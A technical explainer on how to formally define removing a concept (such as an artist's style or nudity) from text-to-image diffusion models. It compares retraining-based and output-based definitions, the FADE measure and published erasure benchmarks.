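# Formal definitions of concept removal for text-to-image generative models

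## Background: how the models work and what a definition of removal must fix

A text-to-image model turns a prompt, such as "a village at night in the style of Van Gogh", into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, including copyrighted paintings, photographs of private people and sexually explicit pictures. The trained models can imitate all of these on request. Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, is the attempt to remove one such ability from a trained model without training a new one. The original model is the model before erasure, and the erased model is the model after it.

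Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list more than two dozen methods for removing a concept. Some train part of the network further, some compute new weights directly from a formula, and some leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates an image. According to the survey, their common goal is that a prompt naming the concept must not produce an image typical of it. This goal does not cover prompts that describe a Van Gogh without naming the painter, and it sets no limit on how often the model may fail. A model that returns grey static for every prompt would also meet it.

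### How the models make an image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released model family used in most erasure experiments. The design has three trained parts.

A pair of networks called an autoencoder compresses the images. Its encoder shrinks an image $x$ to a small array of numbers $z$, called a latent, and its decoder rebuilds a close copy of $x$ from $z$. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid of cells. The model does all its generation on that grid, mostly to save computation, because training a strong model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days.

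The text encoder turns the prompt $y$ into the prompt embedding $e(y)$, a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion typically uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

The denoiser does the drawing. Its training starts by spoiling images. From a clean latent $z_0$ the procedure makes a series of ever noisier ones, at each step shrinking the previous latent slightly and adding fresh Gaussian noise $\eta_t$:

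$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\eta_t ,$$

until at step $T$ hardly anything but noise remains. The numbers $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, set the pace. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, a network with weights $\theta$, receives a noisy latent, the step number and the embedding of the image's caption, and has to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in that latent. Training lowers the average squared error

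$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y))\big\|_2^2 .$$

The caption enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query vector for each position in the latent, and a key and a value for each vector in the embedding. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer's output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt d)\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Each position receives a weighted average of the values, with more weight on those whose keys better match its query. In this design, the prompt affects the picture only through the embedding. Someone who can feed vectors directly into the denoiser can therefore try far more inputs than someone who can only type, and most of those vectors don't correspond to any sentence.

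To make an image, a routine called the sampler draws a latent of pure Gaussian noise, the seed $z_T$. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, the sampler removes some of that noise, and the cycle repeats, 25 to 1,000 times in the models Rombach and colleagues discuss. The decoder then turns the last latent into an image in a single pass.

Nearly every system adds classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler uses

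$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(\varnothing))+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(\varnothing))\big].$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, this is the ordinary prediction. When $s$ is above 1, as it usually is, the prediction moves further in the direction of the prompt. *CACFG* (2026) points out that guided sampling does not correspond to any true diffusion process, even though it makes the images look better. The distribution of images therefore depends on $s$ as well as on the weights.

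Some samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, so one prompt and one seed can lead to several pictures. Others are deterministic, so the prompt and seed together determine the picture. Sampling in newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX is mostly deterministic. As *CLaW* (2026) describes them, these models learn a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed in which a latent should move at each moment, and training fits that field to straight lines from noise to data. A numerical solver then moves the seed along the field to a finished latent, which a decoder turns into an image. The network is often a transformer instead of the convolutional U-Net used in older models. *TrajCFG* (2026) gives the same guidance formula for these newer models, with velocities in place of noise predictions. A definition of removal stated only in terms of images and prompts applies to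 them unchanged, unlike one stated in terms of particular layers.

### Notation, and the trouble with measuring

Let $\xi$ be all the randomness in one run of the sampler, including the seed and any noise the sampler adds along the way. Let $g(v,\xi)$ be the image generated from the embedding $v$ with randomness $\xi$. Then $p(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of the image $g(e(y),\xi)$ over random $\xi$, for a stated sampler and guidance scale. A subscript 0, as in $p_0(x\mid y)$, marks the original model.

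Let $C$ be the set of all images that show the concept. The leak rate for a prompt is

$$P(C\mid y)=\Pr_{\xi}\big(g(e(y),\xi)\in C\big).$$

With a deterministic sampler, a leak rate of 1% means that about one seed in a hundred produces the concept, and does so on every run. With a random sampler, the same seed may produce it on only some runs.

The obvious way to summarize a whole model in one number is the average $\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(C\mid y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the share of prompt $y$ among all prompts. *Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng et al., 2024) defines the goal of erasure as reducing this sum. It also notes that the prompts form an open set that nobody can list, so every measured average depends on which prompts are chosen.

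That choice matters a lot. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images from each of several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran a nudity detector on them. Under explicit prompts, the detector flagged 88.2% of images from the original model and 85.5% from Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the sampler without changing the weights. On the sexual prompts of I2P, a standard benchmark whose prompts are not explicit, it flagged 14.1% of images from Safe Latent Diffusion. Zhu calls the methods that edit weights stable across the two prompt sets. This is true of RECE, which had a rate of 1.4% on both, but the rate for ESD, which trains the denoiser further, rose from 1.9% on I2P to 9.8% on explicit prompts. That fivefold rise is fairly close to the sixfold rise for Safe Latent Diffusion.

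The other weak point is $C$ itself. Nobody has a list of all the images that show nudity, let alone all those in the style of Van Gogh. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) distinguishes an ideal judge, which is always right about whether an image shows the concept, from the detector, the fallible classifier that stands in for it. The gap between the two is large in practice. When Zhu scored the same pictures with a CLIP-based classifier, it flagged 29% to 99% of them, where the first detector had flagged 0.8% to 18%. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, which gives some support to comparisons of which method leaks less. But a threshold such as "below 5%" means nothing in a definition unless the definition also names the detector.

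### Three readings of "concept"

Papers on erasure use the word "concept" for three different kinds of thing. Take Van Gogh's style.

One way to define a concept is as a set of images, the $C$ above. For Van Gogh's style, the set contains every possible picture that looks like a Van Gogh, whoever made it. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) formalise a concept this way in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, as a function that returns 1 for an image that shows the concept and 0 for any other.

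It can also be a set of training examples, the captioned pictures from which the model learned the style. In the data behind Stable Diffusion, Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 images for Van Gogh. Searching captions is no substitute for checking the images themselves, because averaged over the concepts they studied, only 60% of the images whose caption names a concept actually contain it. They also estimate that a model starts to imitate a face or a style after between 200 and 600 images. If that estimate is about right, a deletion that misses 1% of the Van Gogh images leaves about 2,100 behind, several times the number at which imitation starts.

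The concept can also be a set of words. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) assigns each concept a set of tokens, the words and word pieces that the text encoder reads, and defines erasure as complete when no prompt containing those tokens produces an image with visible evidence of the concept. For Van Gogh, the set might contain "Van Gogh" and "Vincent".

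These sets overlap, but none of them determines the others. A photograph of a museum shop may have Van Gogh's name in its caption but show none of his work. A student's pastiche captioned "swirly night sky" belongs to $C$, but a search for the name would miss it. The prompt "cypresses under a whirling sky, thick paint, 1889" contains neither token, so a model that produces a perfect imitation from it still satisfies the word-based requirement. Meng and colleagues raise this objection to methods that train on a collected list of texts, because the list will always miss some texts that contain the concept, and even a text that does not openly suggest the concept can lead the model to it.

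People who want a concept removed usually care about the images, so $C$ should be the default reading. Definitions based on training examples or words need a further argument that removing those examples or words also removes $C$ from the model's output, and that argument often fails.

### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that are both called "unlearning". Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the model's weights, while suppression keeps particular content out of the model's outputs.

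Nobody knows how to find one picture's contribution inside a trained network and delete it like a row in a database. The dependable way to remove data is to take it out of the training set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call the result the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues put that phrase in quotation marks because retraining removes only what someone can identify in the data, and models generalise from the rest. Their example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. These include no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produces an image that a court could well find too close to the character.

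Suppression has the opposite problem. Further training can make an output rarer, and a filter can block it after it is generated, but the model's weights may still hold the ability to produce it. A filter for Spiderman even has to contain a good deal of information about Spiderman to work.

Whether someone needs removal or suppression depends on their complaint. A person who never consented to the use of their photographs may want removal, and may not mind what the model draws afterwards. The Court of Justice of the European Union required suppression in 2019, when it ruled that Google must keep certain results from searchers in the relevant countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying records. Mansi and colleagues make the same distinction for mathematical guarantees. Earlier work on certified unlearning bounds the distance between an edited model's weights and those of a retrained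 model, but such a bound does not establish whether a determined user can still make the model generate the concept.

Almost every erasure method for image models suppresses the concept, yet researchers often judge these methods by a removal standard. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained without the unwanted data as the ideal reference, but its method trains the model towards an altered version of the original model's distribution. These two targets can differ greatly for a prompt that names the concept.

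### What a definition has to fix

A definition of removal has to settle five matters, and published ones often leave one or two of them unsaid.

A definition of removal has to name the things it compares. The simplest kind checks individual images with a detector. Meng and colleagues require the detector to return 0 for every image the model can generate from any text. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the erased model's whole distribution with that of a model trained without the data. George and colleagues also compare distributions, but use the original model as the reference.

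A definition must also state which inputs it covers. These can range from prompts that name the concept, through an average over a fixed population of prompts, to every possible text. Mansi and colleagues use a region of embeddings around one reference prompt. Inputs can also be something other than text. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) gave erased models partly masked pictures and partly denoised latents from the original model, and in another test they added extra noise at every sampling step. Their results for UCE, a method that rewrites cross-attention weights by formula, varied widely with the input. With ordinary prompts for the erased concept, a classifier recognised it in 4.4% of images. This rose to 71.2% with embeddings optimised to bring the concept back, and to 42.7% when UCE's model finished pictures for which the original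 model had done the first 5 of 50 steps. Depending on its tolerance, a definition restricted to ordinary prompts would pass this model, but one that covered either of the other two kinds of input would fail it.

The inputs a person can control depend on their access to the model. A website user can type a prompt and perhaps choose a seed. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also insert any embedding, change the sampler, compute gradients through the weights to search for a prompt that produces the concept, or train the model further. Mansi and colleagues distinguish attackers who prepare their prompts without the erased model from attackers who optimise directly against it. The usual measure in tests of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of a finite set of attack prompts that still produce the concept. Unlike a leak rate, it depends on how hard and how skilfully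 the attacker searched for those prompts.

A definition must also set a tolerance, the rate at which the model may still produce the removed concept. The tolerance can't usefully be zero, because no finite test can confirm that a model never leaks. If 1,500 samples show no leak, Zhu can conclude with 95% confidence only that the leak rate is below about 3 in 1,500, or 0.2%. That may be low enough for one user, but it would allow up to 2,000 leaks a day in a service that makes a million pictures a day. Workable definitions therefore set a tolerance above zero, and careful ones also state the confidence with which a test must establish it.

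Finally, a definition must fix what the model keeps. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure* requires that prompts for neighbouring concepts (for Van Gogh, other painters of the time) give nearly the same distribution of images as before, and that images for unrelated prompts be indistinguishable from the original model's in quality and variety. George and colleagues ask for closeness on each prompt, since a good average over many prompts can hide damage to a few. Preserving other concepts competes with erasing the target. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the optimised-embedding attack succeeded 6.3% of the time against STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, and 71.2% of the time against UCE. But a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of STEREO's images, compared with 75.0% of UCE's.

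### Three test cases

One way to find out what a definition requires is to apply it to models whose status is clear in advance. We will use the same three idealised models, each extreme in a different way, for every definition that follows.

**The filtered model** is the original model with a perfect judge at the exit. Whenever an image shows the concept, the system throws it away and draws again with fresh randomness. The images that get through follow the distribution

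$$p_{\text{filt}}(x\mid y)=\frac{p_0(x\mid y)\,\mathbf 1[x\notin C]}{1-P_0(C\mid y)},$$

where $\mathbf 1[x\notin C]$ equals 1 for images outside $C$ and 0 for the rest. Its leak rate is exactly zero for every prompt, and any two harmless images keep their relative odds. George and colleagues aim at a softened form of this distribution. The price is repeated drawing, on average $1/(1-P_0(C\mid y))$ attempts for each picture. At the 88.2% that Zhu measured for nudity in the original model, that comes to about eight and a half. If some prompt gave the concept every single time, the system would never return anything, and the formula would divide by zero. The weights, meanwhile, are the original's down to the last digit. This is suppression at its best with no removal whatsoever, and whoever holds the files can simply leave the filter out.

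**The never-trained model**, the pure case of removal, has the original's architecture but was trained on no examples of the concept. How close a retrained model comes to this depends on how thoroughly its developer searched for examples. When Cho and colleagues asked models trained without Van Gogh examples for pictures in his style, the models produced pictures in one recognisable wrong style, heavy on brown and blue with wavy patterns in the background. The same style appeared when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. Lu and colleagues similarly say that prompts of random letters tend to yield a coherent picture. A coherent picture of something else, the usual sign of successful erasure, is therefore equally compatible with a model that has no knowledge of the concept and one that merely avoids it.

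A never-trained model can also have a leak rate above zero, because it can generalise to $C$, much as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, built something close to a never-trained model for painting as a whole. They trained the autoencoder and denoiser from scratch on 9.11 million photographs, after filters had cut the number of images with visible artwork from 315 to about 70 in 10,000. They also replaced CLIP, which may carry visual knowledge of art, with a text encoder trained only on text, since a model is never-trained only if each of its parts is. They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists on between 9 and 50 paintings. In a comparison of style, 76.2% of participants preferred the add-on's pictures to those Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name. Evidently, someone with the weights and a few dozen paintings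 can add the concept to a model that never had it.

**The ruined model** outputs random noise for every prompt. Bogen and colleagues observe in a footnote that unlearning can always be made effective by destroying so much that nothing useful remains, but that this hardly counts as success because it isn't targeted. This example exposes definitions that don't specify what must survive. If every pixel takes each of its possible values with equal probability, the model can produce any picture, including a Van Gogh. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, the chance of any particular picture is 1 in $256^{786{,}432}$. A definition that allows no leak, however small, would therefore reject even this model.

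## Matching a model retrained without the concept

The clearest case of a model without a concept is one that was never trained on it, and the oldest definition of removal uses such a model as the standard. Erasure succeeds if nobody can distinguish the erased model from a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on data without examples of the concept. The strict form of this definition lets an observer test the weights in any way, while the output form considers only the generated images.

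### The strict form: the same distribution over weights

The strict form comes from research on deleting personal records. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan et al., 2019) starts from an email in which UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. A researcher can easily delete a participant's row from a table, but models already trained on the table still depend on that row.

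Write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the training data, $D_C$ for the training examples of the concept and $U$ for the erasure procedure. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run. $A(D)$ is therefore a random draw from many possible models. Ginart and colleagues require the edited model and the retrained model to have the same distribution. They state this for one deleted record, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) states it for a whole set:

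$$U(A(D),D,D_C)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus D_C).$$

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small difference. If we extend their condition from one record to a set, it says that for every collection $S$ of possible weights

$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_C)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus D_C)\in S]+\delta ,$$

and that the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the noise $\epsilon$ that a denoiser predicts. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are equal.

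This condition is very strong because $S$ can represent any property of a model. Let $S$ contain all the weights that produce a recognisable Van Gogh for at least one prompt on some fixed list. Suppose 1% of retrained models have this property and an erasure procedure meets the condition with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.0001$. Then at most about 1.1% of erased models have it. The same reasoning applies to a search for adversarial embeddings, a change of sampler, or further training on a few paintings. An erased model that met the strict form would be no easier to attack than a retrained one, up to the tolerance.

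Closeness of the weights is a poor substitute, as Guo and colleagues show with a small example. In their linear regression, the $i$-th training example has a 1 in position $i$, zeros everywhere else, and the target value $i$. If training starts from zero, the weight $w_i$ becomes non-zero only if example $i$ was in the data. An erasure procedure that shrinks $w_i$ to 0.001 produces weights very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who looks at $w_i$ can still tell that the example was there.

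### Where a proof exists

Ginart and colleagues met the exact condition for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres. One of their two algorithms rounds every centre to a grid. Removing one point from a large group usually moves the group's average too little to change the rounded centre, so the algorithm checks for a change and retrains only if it finds one. Across six datasets, the two algorithms made deletion more than 100 times faster on average.

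Guo and colleagues proved their version for linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, which includes logistic regression. At the trained weights $w^*$ the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Taking away one example leaves an imbalance, equal in size to that example's own gradient $\Delta$. The procedure corrects the imbalance with a single Newton step,

$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta ,$$

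where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. For least-squares regression the step lands exactly on the retrained weights. For other losses it leaves a small gradient, whose direction could still give the removed example away. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, large enough to drown the leftover gradient. Each removal uses up part of this cover, and when it runs out the developer has to retrain.

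The same method works for a linear layer on top of a neural network, provided that the network's own training data need no deletion or that its training already hid the influence of each individual example. In a test on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues accepted lower accuracy (83.3% instead of 88.6%) so that they could remove more than 10,000 examples before having to retrain, using less than 1/250 of the computation needed to retrain each time. The guarantee covers only the last layer, not the billion Instagram pictures used to train the network beneath it.

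Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, extended the proofs to convex losses in general and asked how many examples a procedure can delete before the model gets noticeably worse on new data. With $n$ examples and $d$ weights, their algorithm can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$. Training with differential privacy instead, which hides the presence of every individual example from the start, allows only about $n/\sqrt d$. For a model with 100 million weights, ignoring constant factors, these limits are 1% and 0.01% of the data.

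These results do not carry over easily to image generators. A denoiser's loss is not convex, and Guo and colleagues list such losses as unsupported. The matrix $H$ for 100 million weights would have $10^{16}$ entries. Guarantees for non-convex models exist, but Gupta, Jung and colleagues write in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that most earlier ones hold only if people decide what to delete without regard to the models already published. Bogen and colleagues write that researchers developed nearly all such methods for models that classify or predict, and that these methods don't translate directly to generative models.

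Large concepts are a further obstacle. Differential privacy satisfies the strict form without any editing, but its tolerance grows in proportion to the number of examples it has to hide. Hiding all 213,000 Van Gogh images in Stable Diffusion's data with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000005 for each image. A model trained to hide any group of that size would hardly have learned to imitate a painter.

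### The output form and the FADE measure

The output form requires the erased model and the retrained model to give the same distribution of images for every prompt:

$$p_u(x\mid y)=p_r(x\mid y)\quad\text{for all } y,$$

where $u$ marks the erased model and $r$ the retrained one. It needs a tolerance, because two retrained models that started from different random weights also differ a little.

Cho and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity they call FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. For a given prompt $y$,

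$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid y)}{p_u(x\mid y)}\right]+\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid y)}{p_r(x\mid y)}\right].$$

Each term is a KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are equal. The first term is large if the retrained model often makes images that the erased model would almost never make. The second is large if the same is true with the two models swapped.

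Nobody can cheaply compute the probability that a diffusion model gives to a particular image, so Cho and colleagues replace it with something the denoiser does provide. The theory of diffusion models gives an upper bound on the negative log-probability of an image. The bound has a part that no trained weight affects, a small part for the last denoising step, and a sum of squared errors in predicting noise:

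$$-\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\;\le\;\text{const}+L_0+\sum_{t>1}\gamma_t\,\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y))\big\|^2,\qquad \gamma_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)} .$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product $\alpha_1\cdots\alpha_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds at step $t$. Now write down this bound for both models and subtract. The constant cancels. If we also assume that the bound is equally loose for both models, and that $L_0$ is about the same, what remains is

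$$\log\frac{p_r(x\mid y)}{p_u(x\mid y)}\;\approx\;\sum_{t>1}\gamma_t\,\mathbb E\Big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_u\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_r\|^2\Big],$$

where $\epsilon_u$ and $\epsilon_r$ are the two models' noise predictions. In practice, Cho and colleagues generate images with the retrained model, add noise to them at 100 levels, let both denoisers predict the noise, and add up the differences in error. Then they do the same with images from the erased model.

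The assumption of equal looseness is reasonable for two retrained models, since they have the same architecture and training objective. It is less safe for an erased model, which was trained further with a different objective. The noise errors also describe sampling without classifier-free guidance, while most users only see images sampled with it. Because an estimate can be negative, Cho and colleagues take the absolute value of each term before adding them, so some errors count as distance. A score of 180 is therefore not a reliable count of nats, though these problems are unlikely to obscure the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 180.

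### The three test cases

The never-trained model passes both forms by construction, and it passes even if it sometimes draws a Van Gogh.

The filtered model fails the strict form. Let $S$ be the set of weights that produce a Van Gogh-style image on request when the output is unfiltered. The original weights nearly always belong to $S$ and retrained weights hardly ever do, so the inequality holds only if $\delta$ is close to 1, which makes it vacuous. The filtered model also fails the output form, because its probability for any image in $C$ is exactly zero. If the retrained model gives those images any probability, the first term of FADE is infinite, and the exact measure gives the worst possible score to a model that never produces them. The approximation by denoising errors would not account for the filter, since the filter is not part of the denoiser.

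The ruined model fails the output form on every ordinary prompt, because a retrained model can still draw ordinary subjects such as a dog. The definition therefore has the advantage of not requiring a separate clause about what the model has to keep. Guo and colleagues' version of the strict form also rules out the ruined model, but Sekhari and colleagues' version does not. Their version compares the edited model with a retrained model that has itself gone through the unlearning procedure, with an empty list of deletions. A procedure that always returns a noise generator meets this condition with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$. Sekhari and colleagues exclude it with a separate accuracy requirement, and anyone who uses their definition for images needs that requirement too.

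### What the measurements show

Cho and colleagues tested the output form on *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built by using the online service Fotor to convert 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object into 60 styles each. The artificial styles make generated images easier to classify. A classifier identified the style of 98% of the images from a model trained on this collection, but of only about half the images in a comparable test with real artists' styles.

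The base model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on the whole collection. The retrained models learned from the collection without the pictures labelled Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Cho and colleagues applied four erasure methods (ESD, EDiff, SalUn and SHS) to the base model, one style at a time. All four change the weights by further training. Each cell below gives the FADE score against a retrained model, followed by the share of images in which the classifier did not recognise the target style.

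| Model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second retrained model | 0.27 (100%) | 1.03 (99%) | 1.92 (99%) |
| Base model before erasure | 84.4 (0%) | 86.0 (0%) | 108.2 (0%) |
| ESD | 180.9 (100%) | 176.3 (100%) | 209.4 (100%) |
| EDiff | 334.7 (99%) | 341.5 (100%) | 327.8 (98%) |
| SalUn | 214.6 (74%) | 213.3 (89%) | 216.9 (26%) |
| SHS | 171.6 (77%) | 186.2 (97%) | 149.2 (88%) |

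ESD and EDiff score close to perfect on the classifier, but every method increased the model's distance from the retrained one, as measured by FADE.

When prompted for Van Gogh's style, the retrained models paint in the same wrong style each time, whereas ESD and EDiff produce images with hardly any style. Cho and colleagues attribute this lack of style to the two methods' training targets, which replace the unwanted style with unprompted or style-neutral images. The retrained models are probably consistent because the denoiser still receives "Van Gogh style" as a specific list of vectors, and it has learned to respond to 57 other style names by painting in some style. It would therefore respond to the unfamiliar name in the same way, and a second training run with the same data and vectors would produce a similar style.

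FADE therefore measures what a model generates in place of a Van Gogh at least as much as whether it generates one. SalUn's model still produced the recognisable style in 74% of its Van Gogh images, yet it scored nearly the same as ESD's model, which never did. The base model produces the style every time and scores better than both. Ranking erasure methods by FADE is close to useless to a painter who wants the imitations to stop. Only a score near the level of two retrained models is very informative, and no method came close.

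### What the "retrained" models had already seen

The definition requires a retrained model to be trained from scratch. Cho and colleagues repeat this when they introduce the gold standard, but they don't give the starting weights of the retrained models in the image experiment, either in the main text or in the appendix. Those models very probably started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the base model did. Without the three styles, the collection holds about 23,000 pictures of 20 kinds of object, which is very few for training a text-to-image model from random weights. Yet the retrained models score 49.8 on a standard measure of image quality, close to the base model's 49.0.

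If so, the reference models' training data already included the real painters' work and lacked only Fotor's imitations of it. The experiment then tests whether erasure undoes the fine-tuning on one commercial filter, which is a legitimate but much narrower question. It also casts doubt on what the retrained models' wrong style shows. According to the appendix, these models produce red and blue watercolours for "Monet" and images with a cool blue tone for "Van Gogh". A model that was never trained on either painter could produce such images, but so could one that retains faint traces of the originals. The style classifier can't distinguish these cases, because its training examples of "Van Gogh" were Fotor's pictures.

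The language half of the same study doesn't have this problem. Cho and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, who can't have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Asked for the profession of one author's father, three retrained models gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of 15%, 41% and 18%. The answer is a plausible guess, and models that weren't trained on the facts tend to make similar guesses. Among the five unlearned models, the highest probability for that answer was about one in a billion, and several of the other four models had collapsed into repeating a single word. No method brought FADE down to the level measured between two retrained models in this setting either. The language experiments provide good support for the central finding that current erasure doesn't reproduce the behaviour of a model that never learned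 the concept. For images, a clean test would need a model trained from random weights on a collection without the painter, which the UnlearnCanvas experiment probably didn't use.

### Which examples to leave out

The definition compares the erased model with $A(D\setminus D_C)$, so it is incomplete until someone specifies which training examples belong to $D_C$. This is often easy for a person's own records, because deletion laws tend to cover a definite set, such as all data from one user account. The choice of examples can be close to arbitrary when the target is a concept.

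Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as their example. If a developer removed every copyrighted image of the character that a search found, the data would still contain people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and a model can learn the character from those. If the developer also removed comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and everything with a human shape, the retrained model would probably not draw Spiderman, but it would also lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. A request about a private person raises the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether to remove family photographs or pictures in which the person walks past in the background.

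Each choice of $D_C$ gives a different retrained model, and so a different standard. An erased model may match the model retrained without the images on the short list but not the one retrained without those on the long list. A claim that a method "matches retraining" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the list. One option is to remove every training image that a detector assigns to $C$. This makes the definition precise but builds the detector's mistakes into it.

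### Whether retraining stops the concept

Even if everyone agrees on the list, the retrained model may still produce the concept, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. The definition then permits the erased model to produce it just as often. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may likewise produce a deleted phone number again, because it has learned the general format of phone numbers.

A low FADE score doesn't exclude leaks either. Let $a$ be the erased model's leak rate for a prompt and $b$ the retrained model's. If we sort all images into those that show the concept and those that don't, neither KL divergence can grow, and so

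$$(a-b)\,\ln\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}\;\le\;\mathrm{FADE}.$$

If a retrained model leaks 1% of the time, an exact FADE of 0.27, the best figure in the table, still allows an erased model to leak nearly 12% of the time. At 1.92, the figure for Van Gogh, the limit is about 45%. Two models can therefore be as close in FADE as two retrained models are and still differ greatly in how often they leak, which is the one thing the painter cares about. In the actual experiment, the assurance against such leaks comes from the classifier, not from FADE.

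Defenders of the retraining standard can answer that the removed pictures had no influence on what a retrained model draws. This is a good answer to a complaint about consent, but it is weaker than it looks in a copyright case. A company might argue that a model trained without the plaintiff's work would have drawn the same picture, so the work can't have been the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies and derivative works usually remain in the data, and nobody can be sure that the comparison model was trained without the plaintiff's work.

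Researchers adopted retraining to protect privacy, but it can fail even at that. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that when people decide what to delete by looking at a published model, the remaining records come to depend on the deleted ones. Suppose a dozen painters withdraw their work because the published model closely imitates a thirteenth painter. Their absence from the next model then reveals something about the thirteenth, even if that painter's pictures are also deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, finds that a procedure that imitates perfect retraining can also expose the data of people who didn't ask for deletion.

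### Whether anyone can check

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an outsider cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether it satisfies the strict form, because the same weights can result from training with or without the data in question.

At each training step, the algorithm averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient. Suppose a developer logs the weights and the batch at every step, and an auditor checks the log by recomputing each step, accepting small rounding differences. A dishonest developer can replace the batches that contain an unwanted picture with others that have nearly the same average gradient. The forged log passes the audit and shows a training run in which the picture never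 appeared, although the weights are unchanged. Thudi and colleagues carried out such swaps on standard models and datasets. They conclude that a developer can "unlearn" without changing the model at all, and that an audit can only check whether the developer ran a particular algorithm.

Part of this criticism refutes definitions that call a model clean if its weights are close to some weights that clean training could produce, but it doesn't apply to the strict form. Ginart, Guo and their colleagues compare whole distributions, so a procedure that leaves the weights unchanged doesn't pass merely because a clean run had a tiny probability of producing them. The strict form is a property of the pair $A$ and $U$, as Thudi and colleagues say it should be. The criticism still applies to evidence, because one set of weights can't show which distribution it came from. How easily a developer could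 exploit this is less certain. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025) call for a fresh assessment of the strength of existing forging attacks in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that output scores cannot prove forgetting. FADE is also limited in practice because computing it requires a retrained model. Researchers can use it to find out which methods work on a small benchmark, but a company that could compute it for its own product could release the retrained model instead.

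Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compared edited weights with the original ones and identified which concepts a developer had erased. This doesn't by itself refute a claim to match retraining, because a retrained model also differs from the original, and someone who has both can find the missing concept by prompting each model for it. The definition compares the erased model with retrained models, so it doesn't guarantee that the list of erased concepts stays secret.

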